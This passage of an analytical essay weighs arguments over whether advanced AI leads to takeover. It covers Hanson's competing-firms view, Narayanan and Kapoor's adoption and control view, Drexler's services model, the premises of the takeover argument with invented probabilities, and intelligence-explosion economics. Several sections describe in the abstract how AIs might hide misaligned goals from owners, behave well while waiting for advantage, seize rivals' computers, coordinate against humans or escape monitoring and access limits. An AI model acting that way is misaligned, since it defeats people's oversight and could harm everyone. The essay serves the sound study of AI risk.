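Hanson does not appear to have published a revised version of the scenario in 2025 or 2026, and some of what he wrote about AI in 2023 is out of date. He said then that AIs were "not powerful enough to cause us harm", but by the spring of 2026 Anthropic had a model that could hack at the level of a nation state. His account of competition doesn't depend on AIs being weak, though his advice on timing partly does. He wanted people to deal with problems as they appeared and could be understood concretely. That advice is less useful if AI systems go from being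 able to do little harm to being able to do a great deal in only a few years.

### Slow adoption and limited power

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put less weight on competition and more on the time institutions take to change. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. They would also call electricity and the internet "normal," and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

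The essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates four steps between a discovery and its effects on society. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. In slides of the same title for the World Bank, Narayanan gave the example of software. Language models are the invention, AI code editors are a product, early users make simple apps, and in the last step everyone might have highly personalised software. Each step has its own speed limit, so a better model does not by itself speed up the later steps.

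Some of the obstacles have little to do with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, mention American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the harm from the delay is obvious. In law, a tool that makes lawyers more productive may only help both sides fight harder.

They think common figures for the speed of AI adoption mix up access with use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. A survey found that most American doctors used AI, but many of the uses were tasks such as transcribing notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.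 They also often cite radiology. Prospect reported that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, uses some 250 AI models but has still hired more radiologists.

All of these figures predate the agents of 2026, and people who expect rapid adoption think such history will soon be a poor guide. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out their reasoning, which is that an AI as capable as a person could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve the problems that were delaying its own adoption. Newer economic data partly support each side. In *Import AI 459*, Clark (2026) described research by economists who found that the "AI economy" in the United States was growing by about 2,000% a year, but who also had to explain why so little of this growth appeared in national output. Growth that fast can't go unseen in national output for many years,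 but the lag so far is about what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

Slow adoption by hospitals and courts is a weaker answer to the takeover argument because AI companies use their own systems first. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 becomes dangerous while working inside OpenBrain, before any hospital has to decide whether to buy it. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, but a company that uses AI to do AI research is deploying and developing it at the same time.

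Narayanan and Kapoor's second argument addresses this case more directly. They split "intelligence" into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A system that can solve very hard problems may still have little power if people restrict what it can reach. They want many of those restrictions to lie outside the AI, so that it can't remove them by improving its own design. They borrow methods from computer security and safety engineering, such as monitoring, audits, and giving each system only the permissions its task requires. They expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's jobs as AI takes over other work.

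In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said that controlling AI in this way, without first making sure that it has the right goals, did not seem particularly hard. They go further than Hanson, who expects firms to shape how their AIs behave but can accept a future in which AIs own property and make many of the key choices. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can and should control.

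*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, rejects six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that adoption will be slow, that progress has speed limits and that control is enough without alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor felt that a response by Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, mostly failed to address their arguments. The two sides do agree on some points, and in 2025 they were working on a joint statement about them.

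Companies have a commercial reason to turn AI capability into power, even though the two are different. An agent with no access to code, accounts or machines can't do much of the work customers want to pay for. So the argument about power depends on firms continuing to withhold access that would be profitable to grant, and the essay's comparison with earlier technologies gives mixed evidence on whether they will.

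### How Narayanan and Kapoor's claims have fared

In 2025 they made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the people worked in teams with simple software. They argued that huge amounts of computation give a machine a decisive advantage in chess but not in forecasting. Part of the future can't be predicted from existing data, and they thought a good team could already predict nearly all of the rest.

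Alexander objected that humans didn't evolve to win forecasting contests, so there was little reason to think they were near the best possible score. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability is distinctive because of people's mastery of tools, including AI, rather than their biology, so better AI can make people better forecasters too.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction now looks wrong, or close to it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported in November that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on standard questions. That summer, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) had described meeting a company founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Merely matching the best humans would be consistent with the idea that there was little room to improve on them. Profits that large are evidence against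 it, because other traders must have been leaving a great deal of predictive information unused. Narayanan and Kapoor could still point to human teams that use AI, but the AI might be supplying most of the skill in such a team.

They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. This prediction matters more for takeover, since an AI trying to escape might need human help, but it is much harder to settle with a public contest.

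Their position has shifted most on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AIs build better AIs. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere near it, and that their framework would still hold if it happened, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie largely outside the AI's design. They acknowledged in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, July 2026) calls the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a break with the past, and gives recursive self-improvement as an example of such a break.

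Narayanan told the same audience that he wasn't very worried about the possibility, and that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In October he argued on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026) that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for their history to be a guide.

In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation called STABL. The first question on its agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. Its founders expect AI to keep improving quickly and very capable models to be widely available, which Hanson's picture also requires. They still think that how fast society changes will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They now want a wide range of defences against AI risks, including alignment, with much more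 attention to society's ability to absorb shocks and recover.

Their remaining doubt about self-improvement is that AIs do far better when a computer can check the answer than when nobody has defined success in advance. In their own early tests, expert reviewers rejected the AI research papers that agents wrote. Kapoor and Narayanan had already argued for measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, in a paper that the Berkman Klein Center (2026) described in February. An agent that usually succeeds may still fail too unpredictably for anyone to let it do an important job unsupervised.

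Other tests from late 2026 support them on this point. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the published technique, a model learns from its own past mistakes. The agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best efforts achieved only 15% of the published technique's improvement. The test covers a single discovery, so the figure could be quite different for another.

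*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) used a broader set of 45 tasks from about 60 AI researchers. Each task starts from a working baseline, and the score is how much of the gap between that baseline and a perfect result the agent closes. On one task the baseline solves 11% of the problems, so an agent that solves 74% has closed 63 of the 89 remaining points, or 71%. The best model averaged 29.7% across all tasks. No model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about the first and most expensive stage of training. A perfect score may be impossible on many of these tasks, so 29.7% doesn't mean that the model is 29.7% as good as a human researcher.

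OpenAI's own results were higher. Its agents finished 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the harder programming tasks involving the software that runs models. OpenAI said humans were still central to AI development.

This is compatible with METR's estimate that AI help has greatly sped up Anthropic's progress, because agents can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. But it does mean that companies still needed their researchers in early December 2026. It is hard to tell from the tests how long that will last, and scores on such tests have tended to rise quickly.

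### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether advanced AI would be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he pictured it as a large and growing collection of services. One might translate a document, another might design a circuit, and a third might check the design for faults. Each would have a bounded task, with limited time and resources, and would stop once it had delivered the result. Drexler argued that together the services could do anything a superintelligent agent could, including develop new services as needed.

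Drexler's model includes a form of recursive self-improvement. Some services would help people do AI research, and the results would make all the services better, including the ones that do research. No single system would have to rewrite itself or have preferences about its successors' goals. People would choose the goals and could inspect the work at each stage. Drexler accepted that developers could also build general agents with long-term goals, but thought they would gain little because services could do the same work.

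Safety here comes mainly from how people divide the work, so it might hold even inside one dominant company. Hanson's argument depends on rival suppliers. The two views still fit together well, because small, separate services are easier for many firms to sell.

The usual objection is that customers will want AIs to do more than bounded tasks, which is why Carlsmith expected companies to build AIs that plan. A single agent that remembers the whole project can also notice problems that none of the separate tasks covers.

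By 2026 companies had mostly developed general models rather than the specialised systems Drexler expected. Their leading models can write software, do mathematics and run as agents for hours. Specialised systems are still useful, but perhaps not for long. Alexander found that the best AI forecasters were usually specialised systems from start-ups, and that ordinary general models were only about six months behind.

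The way companies organise large jobs looks more like Drexler's picture, as when OpenAI divided the Navier-Stokes problem among thousands of agents. If the company can inspect what passes between such agents, it has many places to check for problems. But copies of one model are a poor substitute for separately built services, because training that gave the model a bad goal would give it to every copy, including any used to check the others.

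### Growth through ordinary work

Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett expect much more dramatic economic change than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but they doubt that a burst of brilliant research will cause it. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Besiroglu said that talking about an "intelligence explosion" was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities, and each made the others more useful. Besiroglu and Erdil had just founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they had a financial stake in this view. Patel had also invested in the company.

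In a 2025 conversation with Erdil for Epoch AI, a research group where both then worked, Barnett thought most of AI's economic value would come from AIs doing ordinary jobs, such as extracting raw materials, manufacturing, maintaining equipment and organising other workers, rather than from the "country of geniuses in a data center" predicted by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Barnett doubted that Anthropic would devote most of its computing power to biological research, which is a small part of the economy. Erdil similarly argued that new technology may need mathematics, but that mathematics is one input to a process with perhaps hundreds of other bottlenecks.

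Erdil expected ordinary work to be harder to automate than chess or mathematics, for an evolutionary reason. Chess programs needed something like a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency to go from the level of a decent club player to that of a world champion. People with similar brains span that range, which suggests that evolution never selected for skill at chess. Nearly everyone can handle objects or adjust a plan when something goes wrong, which suggests that evolution selected strongly for those abilities, so machines may have further to go before they match them.

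In 2025 the evidence seemed to support Erdil. Claude could explain how to get through Mount Moon, a cave in an old Pokémon game, but when it played the game, it wandered around the cave for days. He thought AIs had improved far less at sustained practical tasks like this than at mathematics.

Besiroglu turned this into a rough calculation. Over about ten years, developers had increased the computing power behind the largest models by nine or ten orders of magnitude, and AI had gained about one major ability for every three orders of magnitude. Limits on energy, chips and money might allow three or four more, so further scaling would add about one more major ability. AIs still seemed to need several, such as working coherently for long periods and acting independently. Erdil therefore estimated that AI would automate everything a remote worker can do by around 2045. Besiroglu thought this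 would happen somewhat sooner.

The calculation assumes that computing power sets the pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests otherwise, because it attributes most of the recent speed-up to help from AI. If AIs can find better methods faster than people did, each new ability may require fewer chips.

Erdil had already begun to correct his forecasts in 2025, shortening his estimate for the automation of remote work from 40 years to 30. He had expected AI to take about twice as long as it did to approach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He had also thought the leading AI companies might need ten years to reach $30 billion to $100 billion in yearly revenue, but by 2025 he thought they could do it by 2028 or 2029. The revenue error troubled him more because he considered it better evidence of AI's economic value.

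The agents of 2026 are much more capable than the ones that got lost in Mount Moon. An AI team that can work on a mathematical problem for 88 hours has some of the persistence that Erdil found missing. But a proof has to satisfy fixed rules, and Besiroglu wanted to see AI handle less structured tasks. He said he would change his mind substantially if an AI could finish an unfamiliar video game released after its training, with no guides to learn from, and show the same ability across many other kinds of work. His view would also shift if one company's annual AI revenue reached around $500 billion. In November 2026, Erdil still thought a software intelligence explosion within three years was unlikely.

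People who share this view of where growth comes from also disagree about how soon it will speed up. Erdil expected to wait about 35 years for the economy to grow by more than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row, while Barnett expected to wait 10 to 15. Barnett was only 70 to 80% sure that growth would exceed 30% a year even if AIs could do everything a person can at a reasonable cost.

If these three are right about ordinary work, AI's value will be spread across many industries, and many firms will have a stake in how it behaves. That supports the firm-based picture, but it doesn't settle who ends up with power. The capability premise requires AIs to excel only at the tasks that decide who holds power. An AI could become very good at hacking and persuasion while still unable to assemble a wardrobe, in which case a takeover could come before most of the growth.

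## Which premises of the takeover argument the firm-based picture must reject

If a takeover could come before most of the growth, people who expect AI to develop through competing firms need another reason to think that it won't. Hanson offered one in his Quillette essay. He put the chance of a sudden leap in AI, the "foom" that he and Yudkowsky argued about in 2008, at "much less than one percent", because he thought it required too many unlikely things to happen together.

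### Hanson's list of assumptions

The takeover story that the firm-based picture rejects begins with an AI that is trying to improve itself and finds a much faster way to do so than any earlier method. The method has to work across a very wide range of tasks and through many orders of magnitude of improvement, and the project has to keep it secret. Meanwhile, the AI has to change from a tool into an agent that pursues its own goals. Those goals have to change radically as it grows, and its owners have to miss the change, even though they have every reason to monitor such a profitable and powerful product.

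Hanson had published a similar list a few weeks earlier. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply from March 2023, quotes another condition from it, that the AI must be extremely good at managing its own "now-enormous internal coordination problems". Large organisations struggle with such problems, and Hanson expected a vast AI to face them too. The reply says that a superintelligence would find them easy.

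Most of the list concerns the lead premise. A huge, broad and secret advance would put one project far ahead of the others, and its AI would have to coordinate its own parts to keep that lead. Becoming an agent and acquiring new goals belong to the goals premise, since a mere tool has no goals that could conflict with anyone's. The owners' failure to notice is the detection premise.

Some of these assumptions are stronger than the takeover argument needs. One reader of the Quillette essay pointed out that an AI's goals don't have to change, because it may be misaligned before it gains its new abilities. Others have become easier to accept since 2023. Companies now sell agents that work for hours on tasks people set them, although an agent with lasting goals of its own would be a further step. The size and breadth of the advance are also nearly a single assumption, because a method that made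 an AI much better at AI research would probably improve it at many other things.

Moderate doubt about each condition is enough to produce Hanson's estimate. If six conditions each had a 40% chance of coming true, given that the earlier ones had, the chance of all six coming true would be about 0.4%. But the estimate depends on how many separate conditions there really are.

The order of events also matters. In the discussion below *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson objected that his critic kept using the AI's great intelligence to explain why its owners would fail to control it. He said the AI becomes that intelligent only after it has grown, so its intelligence can't explain why the owners missed the early growth. Another participant answered that they might miss it simply because companies had no good measure of a model's dangerous abilities, and their training systems wouldn't automatically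 stop a run if a model crossed some threshold. Hanson's point still limits the takeover argument, because anyone who relies on a lead must explain how the owners overlooked the problem before the lead existed.

The list omits the premises about coordination, overthrow and seizure. Hanson had no reason to mention coordination, because a single AI that is far ahead of everyone needs no allies. He also didn't dispute the overthrow and seizure premises, presumably because such an AI could take whatever it wanted at little risk. His estimate therefore covers only takeovers by one AI that is far ahead of all others.

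### Why rejecting one premise is not enough

Written out as a condition, the takeover argument is:

capability **and** goals **and** detection **and** (lead **or** coordination) **and** overthrow **and** seizure.

Someone who accepts the capability premise can avoid the takeover conclusion by rejecting goals, detection, overthrow or seizure, or by rejecting both lead and coordination. But to accept the firm-based picture, they must reject the lead premise whatever else they believe, because in that picture many firms will supply AIs of similar ability. They must also reject at least one of goals, detection, coordination, overthrow and seizure to block the version of the argument in which many AIs act together.

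Christiano's scenario of 100 billion AI workers shows why the second rejection is necessary. The scenario does not require any company to be ahead of the rest, so showing that AI progress always spreads quickly would not refute it.

The reverse mistake is to reject only the goals premise. If every AI did exactly what its owner wanted, there would be no AI takeover, but one company could still leave all its competitors behind, and its owners could come to run the world. The "dominance" camp described by Amadori and colleagues expects something like this. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) gives a related warning that AI could concentrate global power in ways that undermine vital political institutions unless people strengthen those institutions' local foundations. AIs that do what their owners want would not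 prevent this and might make it easier.

The competing firms would also differ depending on which second premise is false. If the goals premise is false, AIs mostly share the goals of their makers and customers, and the market works much as it does for other products. If only the detection premise is false, training often produces bad goals, and companies spend a great deal on finding and correcting them. If only the coordination premise is false, the world is full of AIs with bad goals, each kept in check by the others. If only the overthrow premise is false, AIs may attempt revolts, but they fail.

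Someone who rejects the seizure premise can accept that AIs will have aims of their own and still expect them to earn money instead of taking it. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* supports one version of this view. A perfectly consistent agent that wants everything to be red will come into conflict with one that wants everything to be a cube, because each could use all the available energy for its own project, even though red cubes would satisfy both. An AI with looser goals may tend to bring about an outcome in many situations without taking every resource that would help.

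### Possible exceptions

A large lead might not end competition. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how one AI might come to control everything, gives several reasons why the leading projects could stay close together. The leader may make the most money by renting out its AI, which rivals who can afford it could then use to build their own. The leader's methods may leak. Rivals may also catch up because they are repeating research known to work, while the leader has to search for something new. Or the next improvement may cost more than it would earn, so the leader stops and the others catch up.

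If any of this closes the gap, the lead premise is false. If the gap stays open, customers may have a wide choice of products that all run on one company's AI. The sellers of those products would compete, but the company could cut any of them off or keep its best model for itself. The firm-based picture can't allow one company that much power. The rental case shows that a brief lead is compatible with the picture, but its defenders have to deny that any company will have a large lead that lasts long enough for somebody to use it.

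Defenders of the firm-based picture also have to rule out a lead gained by theft. *Paths to singleton* describes a world of AIs that put most of their resources into production and trade and little into defence. A weaker AI that specialised in attack could seize a stronger one's computers, then use them to improve itself and break into better-defended systems. All the AIs might be better off if none of them did this, but the first to switch to attack would have a large advantage. Hanson's evidence that innovation comes in small steps doesn't address theft. A better answer is that the other AIs and their owners could punish thieves. That might work if they could recover the stolen computers before the thief had used them to become too strong.

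For the firm-based picture to hold, the premise that someone gains a decisive lead must stay false after 2026. The same essay assumes that a single agent that gained control of everything would keep it, whereas competition can end in any year. If the chance of a decisive lead opening up were 3.5% a year, it would be about 30% over a decade.

Rejecting the capability premise avoids the result, which applies only to people who accept that premise. But people who expect AI to take longer may still expect it to arrive. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来* ("AI and Our Economic Future"), compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Work that AI has not automated holds back everything that depends on it, so AI could take decades to change growth very much. Jones, a Stanford economist who took leave this summer to work at Anthropic, nevertheless thinks that growth could exceed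 5% a year if AI eventually automated nearly all the weak links. Anyone who agrees with him has more time to decide about the other premises, but still has to do so.

Gradual disempowerment is a different kind of exception, because people might still lose control even if capability were the only premise that held. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) reported that researchers think now is the time to prepare for it. The firm-based picture must reject the two premises to avoid a takeover and keep its many suppliers, but rejecting them doesn't guarantee that people could still correct the AIs those suppliers sell.

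### An example with invented numbers

Assigning a probability to each premise shows how much rejecting it lowers the probability of takeover. These figures are invented to illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of the real risk. Suppose the capability premise has a probability of 0.9, goals 0.5, detection 0.5, lead 0.3 and seizure 0.6. If no project gets far ahead, suppose there is a 0.3 chance that AIs from several projects act together. Suppose also that AIs would certainly win if they were far ahead or united, so the overthrow premise has a probability of 1.

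The chance of a lead is 0.3. The chance that there is no lead but the AIs act together is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Together these come to 0.51, so the chance of a takeover is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.51 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.069, or about 6.9%.

If somebody proved that no project can ever get far ahead, the 0.51 would become 0.3 and the chance of a takeover would fall to 4.1%. More than half of the risk would remain, even though the proof would settle the central question of Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate entirely in Hanson's favour. If instead the probability of a lead stayed at 0.3 and the probability of the goals premise dropped from 0.5 to 0.05, the chance of a takeover would be only 0.7%. But there would still be a 27% chance that one project builds such AIs and ends up far ahead, so this would be much better news for people who fear a takeover than for people who expect competition.

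Doubting a takeover is also quite different from believing in the firm-based picture. On the original figures, there is a 10% chance that nobody builds such AIs, a 6.9% chance of a takeover and a 23% chance that one project gets far ahead without its AIs seizing power. This leaves 60% for a future with several comparable projects and no takeover. The firm-based picture is less likely than that, because the 60% includes futures in which people lose control gradually.

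Multiplying 0.5 by 0.5 is correct only if makers miss bad goals half of the time *when an AI has them*. Bad goals and the failure to notice them may well have a common cause. Raters who can't judge an AI's work may teach it bad goals by mistake, and the same weakness will make those goals hard for them to spot.

Suppose that in half of all cases alignment is hard, and the premises about goals and detection each have a probability of 0.9. In the other half alignment is easy, and each has a probability of 0.1. Each premise still averages 0.5, but the chance that both are true is 0.81 in the hard cases and 0.01 in the easy ones, which averages 0.41 instead of 0.25. The chance of a takeover rises from 6.9% to about 11.3%. Ruling out a lead now lowers it only to 6.6%, close to the original 6.9%.

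A forecaster can avoid the mistake by asking how likely the makers are to miss bad goals if the AI has them. In this example, that probability is 0.82. People can easily say 0.5 by accident because they tend to think about each premise by itself.

### Do long chains understate the risk?

The trap above is one of the better reasons some critics give for distrusting the whole method. Another, which Carlsmith raised about his own estimate, is that people avoid calling any step nearly certain. Someone who privately accepts all seven steps of an argument, but never gives a step more than 90%, will end up with a total of at most 48%. Splitting the steps further would lower the total without any new evidence. Hanson's estimate has the same weakness, since it falls each time he finds another feature of the story to count separately.

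The conclusion that AI won't take over can also depend on many things all being true. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one participant argued that nobody should be more than 90% sure that everything necessary would go right in a race to build superintelligence, so the chance of ruin is at least 10%. The person they were addressing replied that the book had not argued for a 10% chance of ruin. That is a fair defence against Yudkowsky and Soares, who are close to certain of ruin, but it doesn't help Hanson, whose estimate is below 1%.

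Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, counted the premises that experts use. They had AI models extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers. Pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. The difference is statistically reliable, but much too small for either side to dismiss the other's arguments for requiring too many premises. About three quarters of the arguments also left at least one premise unstated, so an argument that looks short may depend on more premises than it states.

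Naming the premises is useful even to someone who distrusts the final percentage. The numbers can mislead, but the firm-based picture has to reject the same premises whatever the numbers are. Someone who accepts the capability premise has not defended the firm-based picture until they give a reason to reject the lead premise.

### Who rejects what

The AI researcher Yann LeCun rejects both the lead premise and, at least where persuasion is concerned, the overthrow premise. According to Koçak and colleagues, he expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry so quickly that nobody gains a lasting decisive advantage. He also expects people to have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, which would work rather like spam filters.

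Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible and compares such control to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more, with no second chance if it failed. The two men agree about what AI can do today, and both consider human extinction unacceptable. They disagree about how fast new abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure, and evidence can bear on both questions.

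Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business at Stratechery, is harder to place. When OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he found the lessons "more encouraging than people realize", which suggests some doubt about the goals or detection premise. He has also called for open American alternatives to Chinese models, which would make a lasting lead less likely. In *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, September 2026), he allowed that companies may sincerely want to slow the development of new models but noted that a slower pace would also suit them commercially. This may be true, but a warning that benefits the companies can still be correct.

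| Who | Rejects or doubts | Accepts or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Lead, coordination, goals, detection and seizure | AIs will become very capable, and a strong enough coalition could kill most people |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Overthrow, because people can limit what AIs have access to; also lead and parts of capability | They are more likely to be wrong if AIs start to build better AIs |
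| Erdil | Lead, at least for the next three years | AIs will eventually do all remote work; he and Kokotajlo disagree about how AIs would then treat people |
| Thompson | Probably goals or detection, and perhaps lead | His view of the other premises is unclear |
| Christiano | None outright | A takeover could come from one company's AIs or from many, and he is unsure about most of the steps |
| Yudkowsky | None | One AI will probably get far ahead, and if several were level they would cooperate against humans |

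Erdil's doubts about a software intelligence explosion support only part of the firm-based picture. They challenge the premise that one AI will pull ahead of the others, and mostly for the next few years. To defend the whole picture, he would also need a reason to expect that many comparable AIs would leave people in charge.

Yudkowsky's premises are more closely connected than they look when listed. According to *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of his book with Soares, the traditional version of his argument is that an AI's values will be warped beyond recognition during the leap itself. If so, the leap that puts one project ahead also gives its AI bad goals, and anyone who thinks the leap is unlikely can doubt both premises at once. Hanson's assumption about radically changing goals also comes from this version of the argument. A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a LessWrong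 post about the book, thought that without some radical break in AI progress the case might be plausible but couldn't be certain.

Hanson rejects more of the takeover argument's premises than he needs to, so his conclusion could hold even if he is wrong about some of them. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he imagined a taxi company that uses an AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stopped sending cars to the right places, the company would soon notice and replace it. The example is more convincing for an AI that fails openly than for one that schedules every car perfectly because it expects to gain something by waiting.

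In the same post, Hanson wrote that he was puzzled by experts who reject Yudkowsky's extreme scenario and still treat AI risk as urgent. Many of those experts don't rely on the lead premise. The usual objection to Hanson is that he has described only one kind of takeover. A reader of the Quillette essay suggested that even the followers who chose "foom" in his poll may have had slower takeovers in mind.

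The objection is right about his estimate but too harsh on his work as a whole. He discusses revolts by coalitions of AIs in Quillette, and in the 2022 post he calls it quite implausible that all advanced AIs would naturally merge into a single system. But his estimate of "much less than one percent" doesn't include any of this. To apply that figure to every kind of takeover, he would have to be nearly as confident about coalitions as he is about sudden leaps. If the other invented numbers above stay the same and a lead is ruled out completely, the chance that AIs act together would have to be below about 7% to keep the total under 1%.

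## Whether one AI project can outrun all the others

Hanson is confident that no project will get decisively ahead, largely because of economic history. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. He estimates that farming societies took about 900 years to double, and the foragers before them about 250,000 years. After another speed-up of similar size, the economy would double in between a week and a month. Hanson accepts that growth could become this fast, but he doubts that one small group would capture the gains. Britain industrialised first and grew rich, but it also sold machines abroad, and within about a century Germany and the United States had caught up.

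Hanson also argues that single advances rarely change everything. One rough measure is how unevenly citations are spread across papers. If a few discoveries accounted for most of the progress in AI, the papers reporting them should collect an unusually large share of the citations, and Hanson saw no sign that citations are more uneven in AI than in other fields. Big advances in AI have also spread from one developer to another. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

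Past cases may be a poor guide for two reasons. First, Google published its method, while the leading companies now keep most of theirs secret. Second, the earlier inventors were all people, who take about twenty years to raise and educate, whereas a company whose AIs can do research can add inventors by copying a file and finding chips to run it on.

### How AI research could feed on itself

A software intelligence explosion doesn't need one great discovery. Thousands of small improvements would be enough if each made the next come sooner, so Hanson's evidence about small steps can't rule it out. Economists model the process with an equation they also use for innovation in general:

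dS/dt = R^λ · S^(1−β)

Here S is software efficiency, or how much useful AI work a company gets from a given stock of chips, and R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra effort. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, R^λ / S^β. While people do the research, R rises only as fast as companies can hire. Once AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling S lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles too. The extra effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and the harder problems divide it by 2^β, so each doubling of S multiplies it by 2^(λ−β).

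Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of S takes six months. If λ is 1.2, the result is an explosion, because each doubling makes growth 1.15 times as fast. The second doubling takes 5.2 months, and S reaches a thousand times its starting value after about three years. If λ is 0.7, progress continues without an explosion, because each doubling cuts the growth rate by 19%. The second doubling takes 7.4 months, and the thousandfold gain takes about 15 years.

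Growth speeds up if and only if λ is larger than β, and how sharply it does so depends on the difference between them. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the ratio of λ to β is 1.2, but each doubling raises the growth rate by only 7%.

Researchers estimate the ratio λ/β from past progress. If software has improved at a steady rate, then R^λ and S^β must have risen equally fast, so λ/β equals the number of times efficiency doubled divided by the number of times research effort did. Twelve doublings of efficiency from ten doublings of effort would give 1.2. In 2025, Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, also put the ratio at about 1.2, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both rapid explosions and rapid slowdowns. Companies rarely publish their research effort or their gains in efficiency, so outsiders have to estimate both.

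Some of the past gains may also have come from bigger training runs, because certain methods help little in small runs and a lot in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. If the supply of chips stopped growing, these gains would stop too. Davidson thinks this counts only slightly against a software intelligence explosion, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and their runs don't grow much in between.

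### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop

The equation assumes that research effort doubles whenever software efficiency does. But researchers also have to run experiments, which take up chips. Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally, so that R is the square root of their product. If better software doubles the thinking and leaves the number of experiments unchanged, R rises only 1.41 times. With λ at 1.2 and β at 1, each doubling of S then multiplies the growth rate by 0.76 instead of 1.15, so growth slows down rather than speeding up.

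In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four leading AI companies to study how far thinking can replace experiments. In their basic model, companies could largely substitute one for the other. A second version allowed for useful experiments having to grow with the largest models. Research then needed both, and adding more AI researchers would achieve little without more chips. Since both versions used the same data, the answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

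The shortage argument has two replies. First, better software can reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Second, a researcher with good judgement needs fewer experiments to reach the same result. The second reply is easier to test, and a benchmark from October 2026 tests it directly.

### What a head start is worth

A six-month lag leaves a rival further behind in ability when AI improves faster. If ability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If ability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable.

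| Ability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a one-month lead | Leader's advantage with a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.12 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.26 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 64 times |

A 64-fold advantage in software efficiency means that the leader gets as much work from one chip as the rival gets from 64. The rival could in principle make up for this with more chips, but no company has 64 times as many as its closest competitor. In Hanson's historical cases, growth was slower, so a long delay put a country much less far behind. If Britain had been 30 years ahead of a country whose economy doubled every 15 years, its advantage would have been only fourfold.

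Even if capability doubles every month, a one-month lead makes the leader only twice as capable as its closest rival. If two companies go through the same process without copying each other, the second follows the first's path a fixed number of months later. The capability gap between them grows while progress speeds up and shrinks when progress levels off, so the leader has only a limited time to use its advantage.

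### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

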